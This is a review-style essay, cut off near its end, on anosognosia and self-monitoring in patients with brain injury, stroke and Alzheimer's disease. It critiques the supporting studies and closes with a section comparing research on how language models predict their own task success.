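In a typical signalling task, the person presses a key for nearly every item on a screen but must hold back for a few. The pressing soon becomes automatic, so healthy people make errors too. In *Cognitive control of conscious error awareness*, Logan, Hill and Larson (2015) gave a task like this to 24 people with moderate to severe brain injuries and 37 healthy people. Participants saw 900 colour words in coloured ink and had to press a key for each word unless it repeated the previous one or matched its ink colour, such as "red" in red, which happened about one time in five. If they pressed by mistake, they had to press a second key when the next word appeared.

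The patients held back correctly 49 percent of the time and the controls 52 percent. The patients signalled 65 percent of their errors and the controls 71 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Logan and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Between 200 and 400 milliseconds after an error, these recordings can show a positive wave called the error positivity, which is larger when people notice the error. In both patients and controls, it averaged nearly 2 microvolts after errors that participants signalled and about zero after errors they did not. The researchers had expected the wave to differ between the two groups but found no significant difference.

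The researchers compared the waves only for errors that patients and controls had noticed. The similar waves therefore suggest that patients' brains respond normally once they notice an error, but they don't show that patients notice errors as often as healthy people. The figures of 65 and 71 percent address that question, but a study with 24 patients could easily miss a real difference of six points.

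The patients were also doing unusually well. They were, on average, more than four years past their injury and scored about as well as the controls on a general test of memory, attention and language. Those who had been confused and forgetful for longer after the injury tended to notice fewer of their errors (a correlation of −0.52), so a more severely injured group might have differed from the controls. The recordings also excluded five patients who had made too few errors of one kind or could not do the task accurately.

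Logan and colleagues report that the controls signalled 29 percent of their errors in the first half of the task and 76 percent in the second, while the patients stayed at about 65 percent. The researchers suggest that the patients' attention flagged, but warn that the groups' different trends could be due to chance or regression toward the mean. The controls' figures are also inconsistent. The controls made about as many errors in each half, so they should have signalled a little over 50 percent overall, not the 71 percent reported.

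Mood also complicates the comparison. The patients reported more symptoms of depression than the controls, although on average not enough to count as even mildly depressed. *Neural evidence that conscious awareness of errors is reduced in depression* (2015) describes reduced awareness of errors in people with depression after a brain injury. Low mood also leads patients to rate themselves lower, so depression may make patients seem better at knowing their limits but worse at noticing their errors.

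### Denying memory loss and monitoring memory

Patients who deny a deficit may be poor at monitoring themselves in general, or only at monitoring the ability they have lost. In *Cross Domain Self-Monitoring in Anosognosia for Memory Loss in Alzheimer's disease*, Chapman, Colvin and colleagues tested this in 35 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. At each of three visits, an examiner asked "How is your memory?" and rated the answer on a scale from full awareness to denial. By these ratings, 57 percent of participants were unaware of their memory loss.

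The researchers tested how well participants monitored their memory using the feeling-of-knowing task described earlier, which covered five people's names and backgrounds. Participants' judgements in this task are predictions, so they are closer to anticipatory than to emergent awareness.

To test how well participants monitored their own movements, the researchers had them play a computer game in ten-second rounds, moving a cursor to catch falling Xs and avoid falling Os. The participant controlled the cursor in some rounds, and the computer controlled it in others. After each round, the participant said who had been in control.

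The unaware participants were much worse than the aware participants at telling which answers they would know, by about one standard deviation. But they were not significantly more overconfident, either about how many answers they would get right or about single questions. In this study, therefore, asking patients to predict their total scores would not have identified those who denied their memory loss.

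In the computer game, the unaware participants did about as well as the aware ones. Chapman and colleagues conclude that unawareness of memory loss is associated with poor monitoring of memory but not of movement, so the mechanisms of awareness are at least partly separate for different abilities.

The evidence about movement is weak, though, because hardly anyone could do the task. On average, participants correctly said they had been in control in 6.0 of 8 rounds, but recognised that the computer had been in control in only 2.4 of 8. They therefore claimed control almost as often when they didn't have it (70 percent of rounds) as when they did (75 percent). If both groups were close to guessing, the task could not have revealed a difference between them. Healthy older people had also done worse on the computer's rounds in an earlier study.

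Chapman and colleagues also report that participants who monitored their memory better were more accurate in the rounds they controlled themselves. The correlation was 0.30 (p = 0.04), but the p-value seems to come from a one-tailed test, which looks for a relation in only one direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, which is not significant. The relation was clearer after adjusting for memory, mood and other factors. But a participant who habitually answers "me" would also score well in the rounds they controlled, so the score may not reflect monitoring.

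### Whether the levels rise and fall together

Whether the pyramid's levels depend on one another matters for research as well as treatment, because some researchers use the ability to notice errors to study self-awareness as a whole. For example, in *The neural basis of impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury*, Ham, Bonnelle and colleagues (2014) divided 63 patients into two groups by how well they recognised and corrected their own errors. If noticing errors has little to do with knowing about a deficit, results from such groups may not apply to patients who deny their deficits.

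If the pyramid is right, patients who know little about their deficits might also notice few errors and foresee few difficulties. O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues tested this in a 2007 study of 31 patients with traumatic brain injury and 31 healthy people. They assessed general self-knowledge with an interview and by comparing participants' questionnaire answers with those of people who knew them well. They measured emergent awareness by whether participants noticed their errors while doing a task, and anticipatory awareness by asking them to predict their performance on several tests.

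O'Keeffe and colleagues found that emergent and anticipatory awareness were strongly related, but general self-knowledge was not correlated with either. This fits Toglia and Kirk's model better than the pyramid, because their model groups noticing and foreseeing errors together as online awareness, and both can differ from stored knowledge. But the way O'Keeffe and colleagues measured awareness could have produced some of this pattern. Both online measures came from participants' own performance on tests, while the measure of self-knowledge depended partly on other people's opinions. Scores from similar situations often agree more closely than scores from different ones, whatever they measure.

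Abreu, Seale and colleagues (2001), in *Levels of self-awareness after acute brain injury*, looked for the hierarchy in dressing, planning meals and managing money. They compared 55 patients' judgements of their own performance with clinicians' ratings, and included ten people without brain injuries for comparison. The patients rated themselves higher than the clinicians did at all three levels of awareness, but the researchers found no statistical support for a hierarchy among the levels. They limit this conclusion to the levels "as defined and measured" in their study and call for new ways of measuring them. They asked about the same activities at each level, so differences between activities can't explain the lack of support for a hierarchy.

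*Metacognitive and online error awareness deficits after prefrontal cortex lesions* (Hoerold, Pender and Robertson, 2013) compared patients who had damage to the front of the frontal lobes with patients who had damage further back. The first group had poorer general awareness and were worse at noticing errors as they made them, but the two kinds of awareness were not significantly correlated. Some patients may have lost mainly one kind and some mainly the other, which would lower the group's average on both without producing a correlation.

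Hoerold and colleagues suggest that general awareness depends on both frontal lobes, while noticing errors depends more on the right one. Their patients with frontal damage also had weaker bodily arousal after errors they noticed. Logan and colleagues found a normal brain response to noticed errors, but they did not select their patients for frontal damage, and brain response is a different measure from bodily arousal.

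The clearest evidence that the levels are linked comes from Dockree, Tarleton and colleagues (2015), in *Connecting Self-Awareness and Error-Awareness in Patients with Traumatic Brain Injury*. They asked 62 patients, and people close to them, how the patients managed in daily life. They also had the patients signal their own errors during laboratory attention tasks. Patients who reported fewer difficulties or greater competence than the people close to them did were less likely to notice their errors on these tasks. The analysis of this relation controlled for other mental abilities.

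This correlation fits the pyramid, in which emergent awareness depends on intellectual awareness, but it also fits the reverse. Dockree and colleagues suggest that failing to detect errors may limit how much patients can relearn about themselves, so poor emergent awareness would hold back intellectual awareness. The researchers compared the two kinds of awareness without following how each developed, so the correlation does not establish which depends on the other.

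The studies' results may differ partly because of their sample sizes. With 31 patients, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, while with 62, about 0.25 is enough. If the true correlation is about 0.3, a study the size of O'Keeffe's will usually fail to detect it, and one the size of Dockree's will often detect it.

Unreliable measures would make the relation look weaker still. Suppose that two kinds of awareness have a true correlation of 0.6, and that each measure has a reliability of 0.6, on a scale where 1 means it is free of random error. The expected correlation between the scores is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

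0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36

A substantial relation would then be barely detectable with 31 patients. Sigala and colleagues report that the four main kinds of awareness measure (comparisons with another person's ratings, comparisons with performance, interviews and clinicians' ratings) agree only moderately, so a weak correlation between two levels of awareness may come from the methods used to measure them. Depression could weaken the correlation further if it both lowers patients' opinions of their abilities and makes them miss errors.

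### Why a correlation cannot test a precondition

The weak correlations count against a strong form of the hierarchy, in which the three levels decline together as awareness gets worse. But the pyramid's central claim is that a patient cannot have a higher level without the levels below it. Many patients could therefore have a lower level without a higher one, which would make the correlations weak even if the claim is true.

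The table shows two invented groups of 100 patients each. For simplicity, each patient either has or lacks intellectual awareness, and either has or lacks emergent awareness.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of awareness | 20 | 45 |
| Intellectual awareness only | 60 | 5 |
| Emergent awareness only | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 20 | 45 |
| Correlation | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In both groups, the correlation between intellectual and emergent awareness is misleading about whether the second depends on the first. Group A fits the pyramid perfectly, because nobody has emergent awareness without intellectual awareness. The correlation is only 0.25, since most patients who know about their deficit fail to notice its effects. In group B the correlation is 0.80, but five patients have emergent awareness alone, which should be impossible under the pyramid.

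To test the pyramid, researchers need to count the patients with each combination of awareness levels. Patients who notice their errors about as well as healthy people but don't know that they have a deficit would be evidence against its base. Patients who accurately foresee difficulties but lack either general knowledge of the deficit or the ability to notice errors would be evidence against its top. If measurements were perfect, one such patient would be enough to refute the claim that a higher level strictly requires the lower ones. Because measurements are imperfect, a few patients will seem to fit a forbidden combination by chance, especially if their scores are close to the cut-off. Researchers would therefore have to test these patients more than once and show that the pattern lasts.

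All three measures would also have to concern the same ability. A patient who denies his memory loss but notices that he has pressed the wrong key does not contradict the pyramid model, because the denial and the error concern different abilities. Toglia and Goverover found that few studies have measured general and online awareness in the same activity.

Signalling an error may not count as emergent awareness in the pyramid model, even when the levels are tested on the same ability. The healthy people in Logan's study had no deficit to know about, yet they signalled most of their errors, so noticing an error cannot in general require knowing that one has a deficit. Recognising an error as the effect of a deficit may still require that knowledge. Researchers could test this by asking patients what caused each error they noticed. A patient who said "my memory has let me down again", but at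 other times denied having a poor memory, would be a much better counterexample than one who only pressed the second key to signal an error.

Schacter's golfing partner comes close, because he blamed his memory for a failure and soon afterwards played the problem down. But he may have known how bad his memory was when he noticed the failure. To rule that out, an examiner would have to ask about his memory shortly before the failure as well as after it. If he first denied any problem, then noticed the failure and blamed his memory, he would have learned of the deficit by noticing its effects.

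*Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role in rapid error prediction in humans* (Modirrousta and Fellows, 2008) provides evidence about the top of the pyramid from five patients with damage near the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients could report and correct their errors about as accurately as 19 healthy people, but they were poor at predicting when errors were likely. This combination fits both the pyramid, which treats foreseeing errors as the more demanding ability, and Toglia and Kirk's model. To tell the models apart, researchers would need patients with the opposite problem, who can predict their errors but fail to notice them as they happen.

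## Whether patients learn from a wrong prediction

A patient can notice that he has recalled only a few words from a list and still insist a week later that his memory is fine. The Cognitive Awareness Model is an attempt to explain where learning from such failures breaks down. Agnew and Morris proposed it in 1998 to explain unawareness in Alzheimer's disease, and Morris and Mograbi revised it in 2013 in *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease*.

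### The Cognitive Awareness Model

As Sigala and colleagues describe it, the model has four parts. The first is a personal database, a store of what people believe about their own abilities. The second is incoming information about how the present task is going. The third is a comparator, which checks this information against the database. If the two don't match, the comparator sends a signal onward and the person becomes conscious of having failed. The fourth part is an update, in which memory stores the failure and the database changes. (It is not the comparator that checks whether a limb has moved as intended.)

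The patient in the earlier example predicts that he will recall 12 of 20 words and recalls 5. His comparator should detect the gap, and he should feel that the test went badly. If he remembers this, he will predict a lower score for the next list, and after several such tests he may stop describing his memory as good.

The comparator belongs to the executive system, which depends heavily on the frontal lobes. The update depends on the medial temporal lobes, which form new memories. Damage to either region can leave the database unchanged. In executive anosognosia, the comparator fails and the patient never becomes aware of the mismatch. In mnemonic anosognosia, the patient notices the mismatch but doesn't retain it, so his opinion of himself doesn't change. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* adds a third kind, primary anosognosia, caused by a breakdown in the connections between parts of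 the system.

Much of the support for the model comes from correlations. Sigala and colleagues cite a review by Dromer and colleagues in which 12 of 15 studies of traumatic brain injury linked poor awareness to poor executive functions. They explain the three exceptions by saying that a patient whose comparator works can still be unaware of his deficits because of poor memory. This explanation is consistent with the model, but it lets the model fit a study whether or not the study finds the correlation.

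Repeated predictions are a better test because the two failures should produce different numbers. The table gives invented predictions for the patient who recalls 5 words. The second and third columns show his predictions for another list of the same kind.

| | Before the test | Straight after it | An hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating works | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Executive anosognosia | 12 | 12 | 12 |
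| Mnemonic anosognosia | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The prediction a patient makes straight after the test shows whether he noticed the failure, and a later prediction shows whether he remembered it. A patient who could neither notice failures nor remember them would look like one with executive anosognosia alone, because he would have noticed nothing to forget. The length of the delay also matters, because Schacter's golfing partner went back to his old opinion within minutes, and an examiner who waited even that long might have concluded that he had never noticed his failure.

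### An hour after the test

In *Anosognosia for memory impairment in Alzheimer's disease*, Stewart, McGeown and colleagues (2010) gave 23 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy older adults a test of memory for word pairs. Participants estimated their performance before the test, immediately after it and again an hour later.

Before the test, the patients tended to overestimate how well they would do. Their estimates became more accurate immediately afterward, but an hour later they were as inaccurate as at the start, which is the mnemonic pattern. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the disease damages a system that updates personal knowledge with recent information. People normally form a general view of their memory from many separate experiences of remembering and forgetting, so patients who forget those experiences within an hour have little to base a new view on.

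Stewart and colleagues also compared patients' ratings of their own abilities with their carers' ratings. Patients with larger gaps between the two scored worse on memory tests, but the gaps were not significantly related to scores on other tests. The patients' return to their original estimates after an hour is stronger evidence that memory loss causes the unawareness, because it is a change within the same people. The gaps would be larger for patients with worse memories even if all the patients rated themselves the same.

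An earlier experiment by Ansell and Bucks (2006) gave a less clear result. Eighteen patients predicted how many words they would recall from each of three ten-word lists and, after a short delay, from a fourth. *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease is caused by a failure to transfer* (Silva, Pinho and colleagues, 2016) re-examines the study's reasoning. The patients' predictions became more accurate from list to list, but not as accurate as those of healthy people. The delayed prediction was a little higher than the one for the third list, as the mnemonic account requires, but the difference was not significant. It was lower than the first prediction, though this difference was only borderline significant. The patients may therefore have kept part of what they had learned, at least for a short time.

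*Preserved online response to feedback but impaired consolidation of information about performance*, a preprint, tested whether patients could judge their performance over longer stretches. Ten people with Alzheimer's disease, 19 healthy older adults and 22 young adults did a reaction-time task with feedback, and rated their own performance after 10, 100 and 500 trials. The patients were accurate over 10 trials, but less accurate than the young adults over 100 and 500.

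The healthy older adults also had this difficulty, so the ratings don't reveal a problem specific to Alzheimer's disease. It looks like a memory problem, since a person has to retain much more to judge 500 trials than 10. Scalp recordings of electrical activity distinguish the groups better. In all three groups, an early response was larger after negative feedback than after positive feedback. A later response, which the researchers connect with attention and memory, was smaller after negative feedback in the patients.

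The researchers conclude that poor storage contributes more to unawareness than poor monitoring does. The early response supports this only in part, because a computer told participants how they were doing. They could therefore react normally to negative feedback without being able to detect their own failures. The study also had only ten patients, so finding no difference in the short-term ratings is weak evidence that their monitoring was intact.

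Other studies have found that monitoring is partly impaired. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* describes two in which people with Alzheimer's disease were poor at judging single answers but could still judge their overall performance or revise their estimate of it. A patient may therefore have both executive and mnemonic failures. He might miss many individual errors but notice that the test went badly overall, and later forget that it did.

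### Six weeks of training

Silva and colleagues randomly assigned 51 people with mild Alzheimer's disease to one of three six-week memory training programmes, with eleven visits from the same experimenter. One group did attention and memory exercises, and the experimenter told them how they had done on each. The second group wore a camera that photographed their day and later looked through the pictures. The third group kept a diary and read it to the experimenter.

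Before the training and about a week after it, all the patients took a memory test with a list of 12 words. The examiner read the list four times. Before each reading, the patients predicted their score, and after it they recalled as many words as they could. They made the first prediction on each visit without any recent experience of the test. If they had learned something lasting about their memory, that first prediction should have been more accurate on the second visit.

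The size of the error in patients' first predictions did not change significantly after the training, and the group that had received explicit feedback did no better than the others. The average first prediction rose from 5.07 words before the training to 5.86 after it, while no group averaged more than 3.64 words on the first attempt at either visit. Within each visit, though, patients adjusted quickly. Across both visits, their average prediction for the second attempt was 4.13 words, and later predictions rose as they learned more of the list.

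The correlations from the first visit also suggest that patients monitored their performance well within the session. Their first prediction was almost unrelated to how many words they then recalled (a correlation of 0.04). But patients who had recalled more on the first attempt predicted more for the second (0.58), so they were evidently using their latest result.

Silva and colleagues doubt that forgetting explains why the first predictions stayed too high. The camera and exercise groups recalled more after training, and patients also predicted that they would recall more, so the researchers argue that patients remembered something of their improvement for a week. In their view, patients retain information about their performance but don't transfer it into the general belief behind their first predictions. This would be a third kind of failure, between noticing a mismatch and revising a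 belief, and more memory practice would not correct it.

Their results only partly support this. They write that predictions rose only in the two groups whose memory had improved. That is true of the predictions for the later attempts, which patients made after recalling some of the words that same day. The rise in first predictions did not differ significantly between the three groups, although the diary group's total recall had fallen. Patients may have raised their predictions simply because they assumed that six weeks of training would help, without remembering how well they had done on anything.

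The feedback may also have been too loosely related to the test. The experimenter commented on training exercises, such as learning a five-item shopping list, but told patients nothing about their scores on the 12-word list. To apply those comments to the test, the patients would have had to conclude that their memory was poor in general.

The study also did not include healthy people. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that healthy adults also make inaccurate first predictions, and that failing to transfer what one has learned may not be specific to Alzheimer's disease. They cite a longer study by Buckley and colleagues that suggests a difference. Over about three years, 535 people without dementia tended to rate changes in their thinking in line with the actual changes. Among 152 people with dementia, the relation was reversed, and those who did worse rated themselves as better.

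### The petrified self

Mograbi and colleagues introduced the phrase "petrified self" in 2009 for a view of oneself that has stopped changing because new information no longer reaches it. The patient still describes himself as he was before the disease because he forms few lasting memories of his recent failures and keeps old, well-established knowledge about himself, such as what his job was and that people relied on his memory.

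There is good evidence for both. According to *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, which two of the model's developers co-wrote, most studies find that people with Alzheimer's disease remember the distant past better than recent years. People in the milder stages can still know facts about their own lives even when they have lost the details of particular events. A man may know that he was a careful accountant without being able to describe a day at the office. He may keep an outdated opinion of his memory for the same reason.

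The review stresses that patients can still change and that the name refers to how they describe themselves when asked. People with mild dementia can still tell a coherent life story, and in one study they were more concerned than healthy people about whether they had remained the same person. Patients may also change their behaviour or feelings in response to failures they can't report.

It is uncertain why patients fail to update, even in Alzheimer's disease. Sigala and colleagues point out that Mograbi's group left open whether the comparator or the storage of memories is at fault. Brain imaging does not settle the question, because many studies link unawareness to the frontal lobes while others link it to weaker connections between frontal regions and the hippocampus. A weak connection could prevent a patient from storing what he has noticed, or from retrieving it when asked about his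 memory.

Amanzio, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *Executive Dysfunction and Reduced Self-Awareness in Patients With Neurological Disorders*, argue that the Cognitive Awareness Model also applies to frontotemporal dementia and acquired brain injury. Sigala and colleagues object that the evidence is uneven. Amanzio's review includes eight studies of Alzheimer's disease, one of frontotemporal dementia and one of brain injury. The frontotemporal dementia study compared awareness with brain structure in 67 patients, and the brain injury study described a single patient.

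The counts understate the amount of evidence from brain injury because Amanzio and colleagues searched for the phrase "reduced awareness", while researchers in that field usually write "impaired self-awareness". Sigala and colleagues cite another review with 95 studies of impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury.

More studies would not be enough, however. Those in Amanzio's review measured awareness with questionnaires, clinicians' ratings or reports from patients and carers. These methods can show that patients overrate themselves, but not whether they noticed a failure and then forgot it. Sigala and colleagues cite some more relevant work on brain injury, in which patients regulated their behaviour accurately at the time but tended to return to their earlier beliefs about their performance. This resembles the results from Alzheimer's disease, but it does not show whether the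 patients with brain injury had forgotten the evidence or remembered it and gave it too little weight.

### Revising beliefs after a stroke

Patients with hemiplegia can separate these possibilities, because many who deny their paralysis have no severe memory loss.

Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, tested whether patients with anosognosia also have trouble revising beliefs unrelated to their bodies. They gave riddles to these patients, to patients without anosognosia and to healthy people. The clues in each riddle pointed more and more clearly to a word, and after each clue participants guessed the word and rated their confidence.

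The patients with anosognosia were unusually confident even when the clues were too vague to determine the answer. They often kept their guess when a new clue contradicted it. General problems with reasoning or memory did not explain this, and all the patients found the right word after the last clue, which gave the answer away. They could therefore revise a belief, but they needed stronger evidence than other people did.

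Patients' trouble with the riddles can't fully explain anosognosia, because a motionless arm is at least as informative as the last clue. Vocat and colleagues propose that difficulty revising beliefs contributes in combination with other losses, such as loss of movement, of the sense of where a limb is, or of attention to one side. These losses could make the evidence of paralysis seem weaker to the patient, more like a riddle's early clues.

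Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, studied how patients revise their beliefs about movement itself. They tested 26 patients who were paralysed on the left side after a right-hemisphere stroke within the previous four months. Eleven had anosognosia and 15 did not. The patients estimated how well they could do everyday two-handed actions, then tried to do them. None of the patients could do any of the actions. They judged how the attempt had gone, then estimated how well they would be able to do the actions in the future. They rated their confidence in each answer.

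The patients did the task once with the objects on their left and once on their right. Many people with this kind of stroke neglect the left side of space, so the researchers expected them to take less notice of a failure there.

Kirsch and colleagues analysed the answers with a Bayesian model, which treats learning as a compromise between an old belief and new evidence. Each counts in proportion to its precision, meaning how certain it is. In the simplest model of this kind:

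new estimate = (precision of belief × old estimate + precision of evidence × observed performance) ÷ (precision of belief + precision of evidence)

Suppose a patient rates his ability to clap at 8 out of 10, tries, and rates his attempt at only 2. If his old belief and the new evidence are equally precise, his new estimate should be 5. If the old belief is three times as precise, his new estimate should be (3 × 8 + 1 × 2) ÷ 4 = 6.5, so he still expects to do fairly well next time even though he fully noticed his failure.

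Precision is hard to measure in people who are recovering from a recent stroke and can't do hundreds of trials, so Kirsch and colleagues used the severity of patients' neglect and their confidence ratings as substitutes. Neglect seemed to affect how far patients used a failed attempt to revise their forecast, but not whether they recognised that the attempt had failed. Difficulty in revising was associated with damage to connections between the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes that help direct attention to important events.

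This is hard to fit into either half of the Cognitive Awareness Model. The patients who recognised a failure had detected the mismatch, and they gave their new forecast immediately afterwards, so they had little time to forget it. They seem instead to have failed to use the evidence, which is how Silva and colleagues explained the failure in Alzheimer's disease. The study is small, though, and neglect scores are an indirect measure of how much weight patients give to what they have seen. Patients can also have either severe neglect or anosognosia without the other, so poor attention to one side can be only part of the explanation.

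### Prediction and feedback as therapy

A therapist can try to help patients learn from wrong predictions by having them predict a score, attempt the task and compare the prediction with the result. If the comparator fails and the patient misses the gap, she can make it hard to miss by writing the prediction next to the result. If he notices the gap but forgets it, he may need to see it many times or keep the written record. If he remembers his failures but treats each one as a special case, she would have to discuss with him what they have in common.

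*A performance-based group approach to the treatment of anosognosia and denial* (Youngjohn and Altman, 1989) describes group sessions that used this method. Patients with brain injuries predicted how they would do on tasks such as recalling words and solving written arithmetic problems, then did the tasks and compared their scores with their predictions. Their predictions were more accurate when they repeated the tasks.

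Repetition may explain some of this gain. The patients with Alzheimer's disease in Silva's study also predicted more accurately on their second attempt at a list, although nobody had told them their scores. Patients may also predict accurately on practised tasks without changing their general view of themselves.

*Treatment to improve self-awareness in persons with acquired brain injury* (Goverover, Johnston and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial with 20 participants. Both groups practised the same kinds of everyday task with a therapist, the control group as part of ordinary therapy. The treatment group also predicted how they would do, considered what might go wrong, chose a strategy, and judged their performance afterwards.

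The treatment group improved more in carrying out everyday activities and on the Self-Regulation Skills Interview, which covers how patients recognise and handle a difficulty. It had no significant advantage on a questionnaire about general awareness or in community participation. Patients may have learned to approach tasks more carefully without changing their overall opinion of themselves. However, with about ten people in each group, the trial could have missed small or moderate effects on these broader measures.

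Video feedback lets patients see how they performed without relying on memory. In *Video feedback on functional task performance improves self-awareness after traumatic brain injury*, Schmidt, Fleming and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 54 people with impaired self-awareness to three groups. All of them prepared a meal four times. One group then sat with a therapist to watch and discuss a recording of themselves, a second discussed the task without a recording, and a third only prepared the meals.

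The group that watched the recordings improved more than the other two in recognising their errors. They also improved more on a questionnaire about their general abilities, which is the best sign in these trials that a lesson went beyond the task. The trial measured error recognition on the same cooking task that participants had practised, so it can't establish whether they would notice mistakes in an unfamiliar activity. People in the third group, who only repeated the task, had the same chance to learn from their mistakes but learned less.

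In *Error-based training and emergent awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Moro, Scandola and colleagues (2015) treated four patients who were still unaware of their paralysis long after their strokes. The therapist asked them to attempt actions they could not do, and then to analyse how they had tried and why they had failed. All four became more aware of their paralysis. The gain was mainly in emergent awareness and extended to more general awareness in only some cases.

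Spontaneous recovery is a less likely explanation in patients whose unawareness has lasted this long, but a study of four patients without a comparison group can't rule it out. It is also unclear which part of the training helped. Failing repeatedly is upsetting, and emotion may itself change what patients acknowledge. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* reports that patients with this condition became more aware of their paralysis after negative emotions were induced, but not after positive ones. A trial of error-based training would therefore need a comparison group whose sessions were equally upsetting but taught them nothing about their paralysed limbs.

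## Language models predicting success before a task

People can question a language model about itself much as they would a patient. Its general statements about what it can do correspond to intellectual awareness, its predicted chance of success on a given task to anticipatory awareness, and its judgement partway through that task to emergent awareness. Researchers who test language models don't seem to use Crosson's three levels of awareness, so this analogy is proposed here, and no study has validated it.

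The review *AI Awareness* (2025) distinguishes metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the clinical tests, because it asks a model to estimate its chance of success before and after solving a problem. It calls the first estimate a feeling of knowing and the second a judgement of learning. The second term doesn't quite match its use in memory research, where a judgement of learning comes before the test.

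Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) make the closest clinical comparison in *Anosognosia in LLMs*. They impaired four models by quantization, which saves memory by storing the numbers inside a model less precisely, and asked the models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their numbers used. None of the models could answer consistently and accurately. Showing the models text they had written didn't reliably help, although watching a video of themselves has helped some patients with anosognosia.

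These questions are about a lasting condition rather than a particular task, so they are closest to intellectual awareness. But a model could get them wrong and still judge its abilities accurately, just as a patient can know that his memory is poor without knowing which part of his brain is damaged. To test whether the quantized models can judge their abilities, researchers would have to ask them to predict their own performance.

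### The probability that I know

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly before proposing any answer. They called this chance the "probability that I know". A model first answered each trivia question 30 times. If it was right 20 times, they created 20 training examples pairing the question with "I know" and 10 pairing it with "I don't know". They then added an extra output that gives an estimate after the model reads the question, and trained the model so that its estimates matched the examples. The ideal estimate for this question would be about 0.67.

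The researchers also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage. They hoped a few worked examples would help it do this on unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they used the extra output instead.

The table gives results for the paper's largest model. One version learned to make the estimates from trivia questions alone, and the other from the first four kinds of question. Neither was trained on the mathematics problems.

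| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

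A model trained only on trivia could predict fairly well which new trivia questions it would get right. Some of this ability carried over to other tasks, but its calibration often didn't. In arithmetic, it ranked questions very well by how likely it was to get them right, but its probabilities were off, and its Brier score was much worse than after training on arithmetic. In story completion, it gave low estimates to almost everything. On unfamiliar tasks it was mostly underconfident, unlike the models that later studies simply asked for a percentage.

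The model's estimates also rose when the researchers supplied a document relevant to a trivia question or a useful hint for a mathematics problem, and the model responded appropriately to misleading hints. In Toglia and Kirk's terms, this resembles appraising the task, because the same question is easier when the answer is provided.

Kadavath and colleagues warn that a model may be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether the model itself can answer it. They compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than the other's, which suggests that the estimates contain some information specific to the model. The patients in the early study by Moulin, Perfect and Jones also seemed better at judging how hard words are in general than at judging their own chance of recalling them.

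*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) studies this problem in newer models. Before attempting a question, the models give yes-or-no predictions, such as whether they could answer it without a paragraph of background. The questions come from six sets that include law, mathematics and science. Models that were more confident than others on one set tended to be more confident on the rest. This looks more like a general level of confidence than a good grasp of particular strengths, which should make a model confident in some subjects and cautious in others. But models that really were better at everything would show the same pattern.

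### Predicting success on coding tasks

Most people who use a model can't add an output to it, so they have to ask for its prediction in words. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* with 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They asked each model for the probability that it would succeed at each task. Separately, they had it do the task and checked the result. They tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

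Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four tests, one of which was these same coding tasks, to see whether more capable models predict their success better. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in overconfidence or discrimination. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better, but most Claude models still discriminated less well than several models from the other families.

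Overconfidence can fall simply because a model solves more tasks while its predictions stay the same. The rise in AUROC among Claude models is therefore better evidence that their predictions improved. But the trend covers only a handful of models, and it doesn't show what caused the improvement. Anthropic may have changed its training in ways that improved both coding and self-assessment.

The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it. Otherwise, a model asked for its chance of writing a working function could write and check the function in its hidden reasoning before reporting a probability. Its answer would then be a post-task estimate, even though the person asking had seen no attempt. Similarly, a patient asked how many words he will remember is making a different kind of prediction if he has already heard the list and silently tested himself on it.

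Switching off the reasoning solves this problem, but a model, like a person, may need to think about a task to judge how hard it is. The results therefore don't establish how well a reasoning model would predict its success if it could think about the task without solving it. They also don't cover the models that have since replaced GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the experiment.

Barkan and colleagues also point out that the probability a model states may not be the estimate that guides its behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model's stated confidence and the confidence researchers calculate from the probabilities of its words measure different things. In a separate experiment, though, Barkan and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities strongly predicted which tasks they chose to attempt.

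### Tasks that a model cannot finish in its head

Another way to get a real prediction is to use tasks that a model can't complete by thinking alone. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) used tasks in a terminal, a program for controlling a computer by typing commands. A model might have to repair a program or set up a server, and it has to run a command to know whether it works. Before giving the models access to a computer, the researchers showed them the instructions for each task and asked them to predict their success as a number between 0 and 1. They asked five times per task and averaged the answers.

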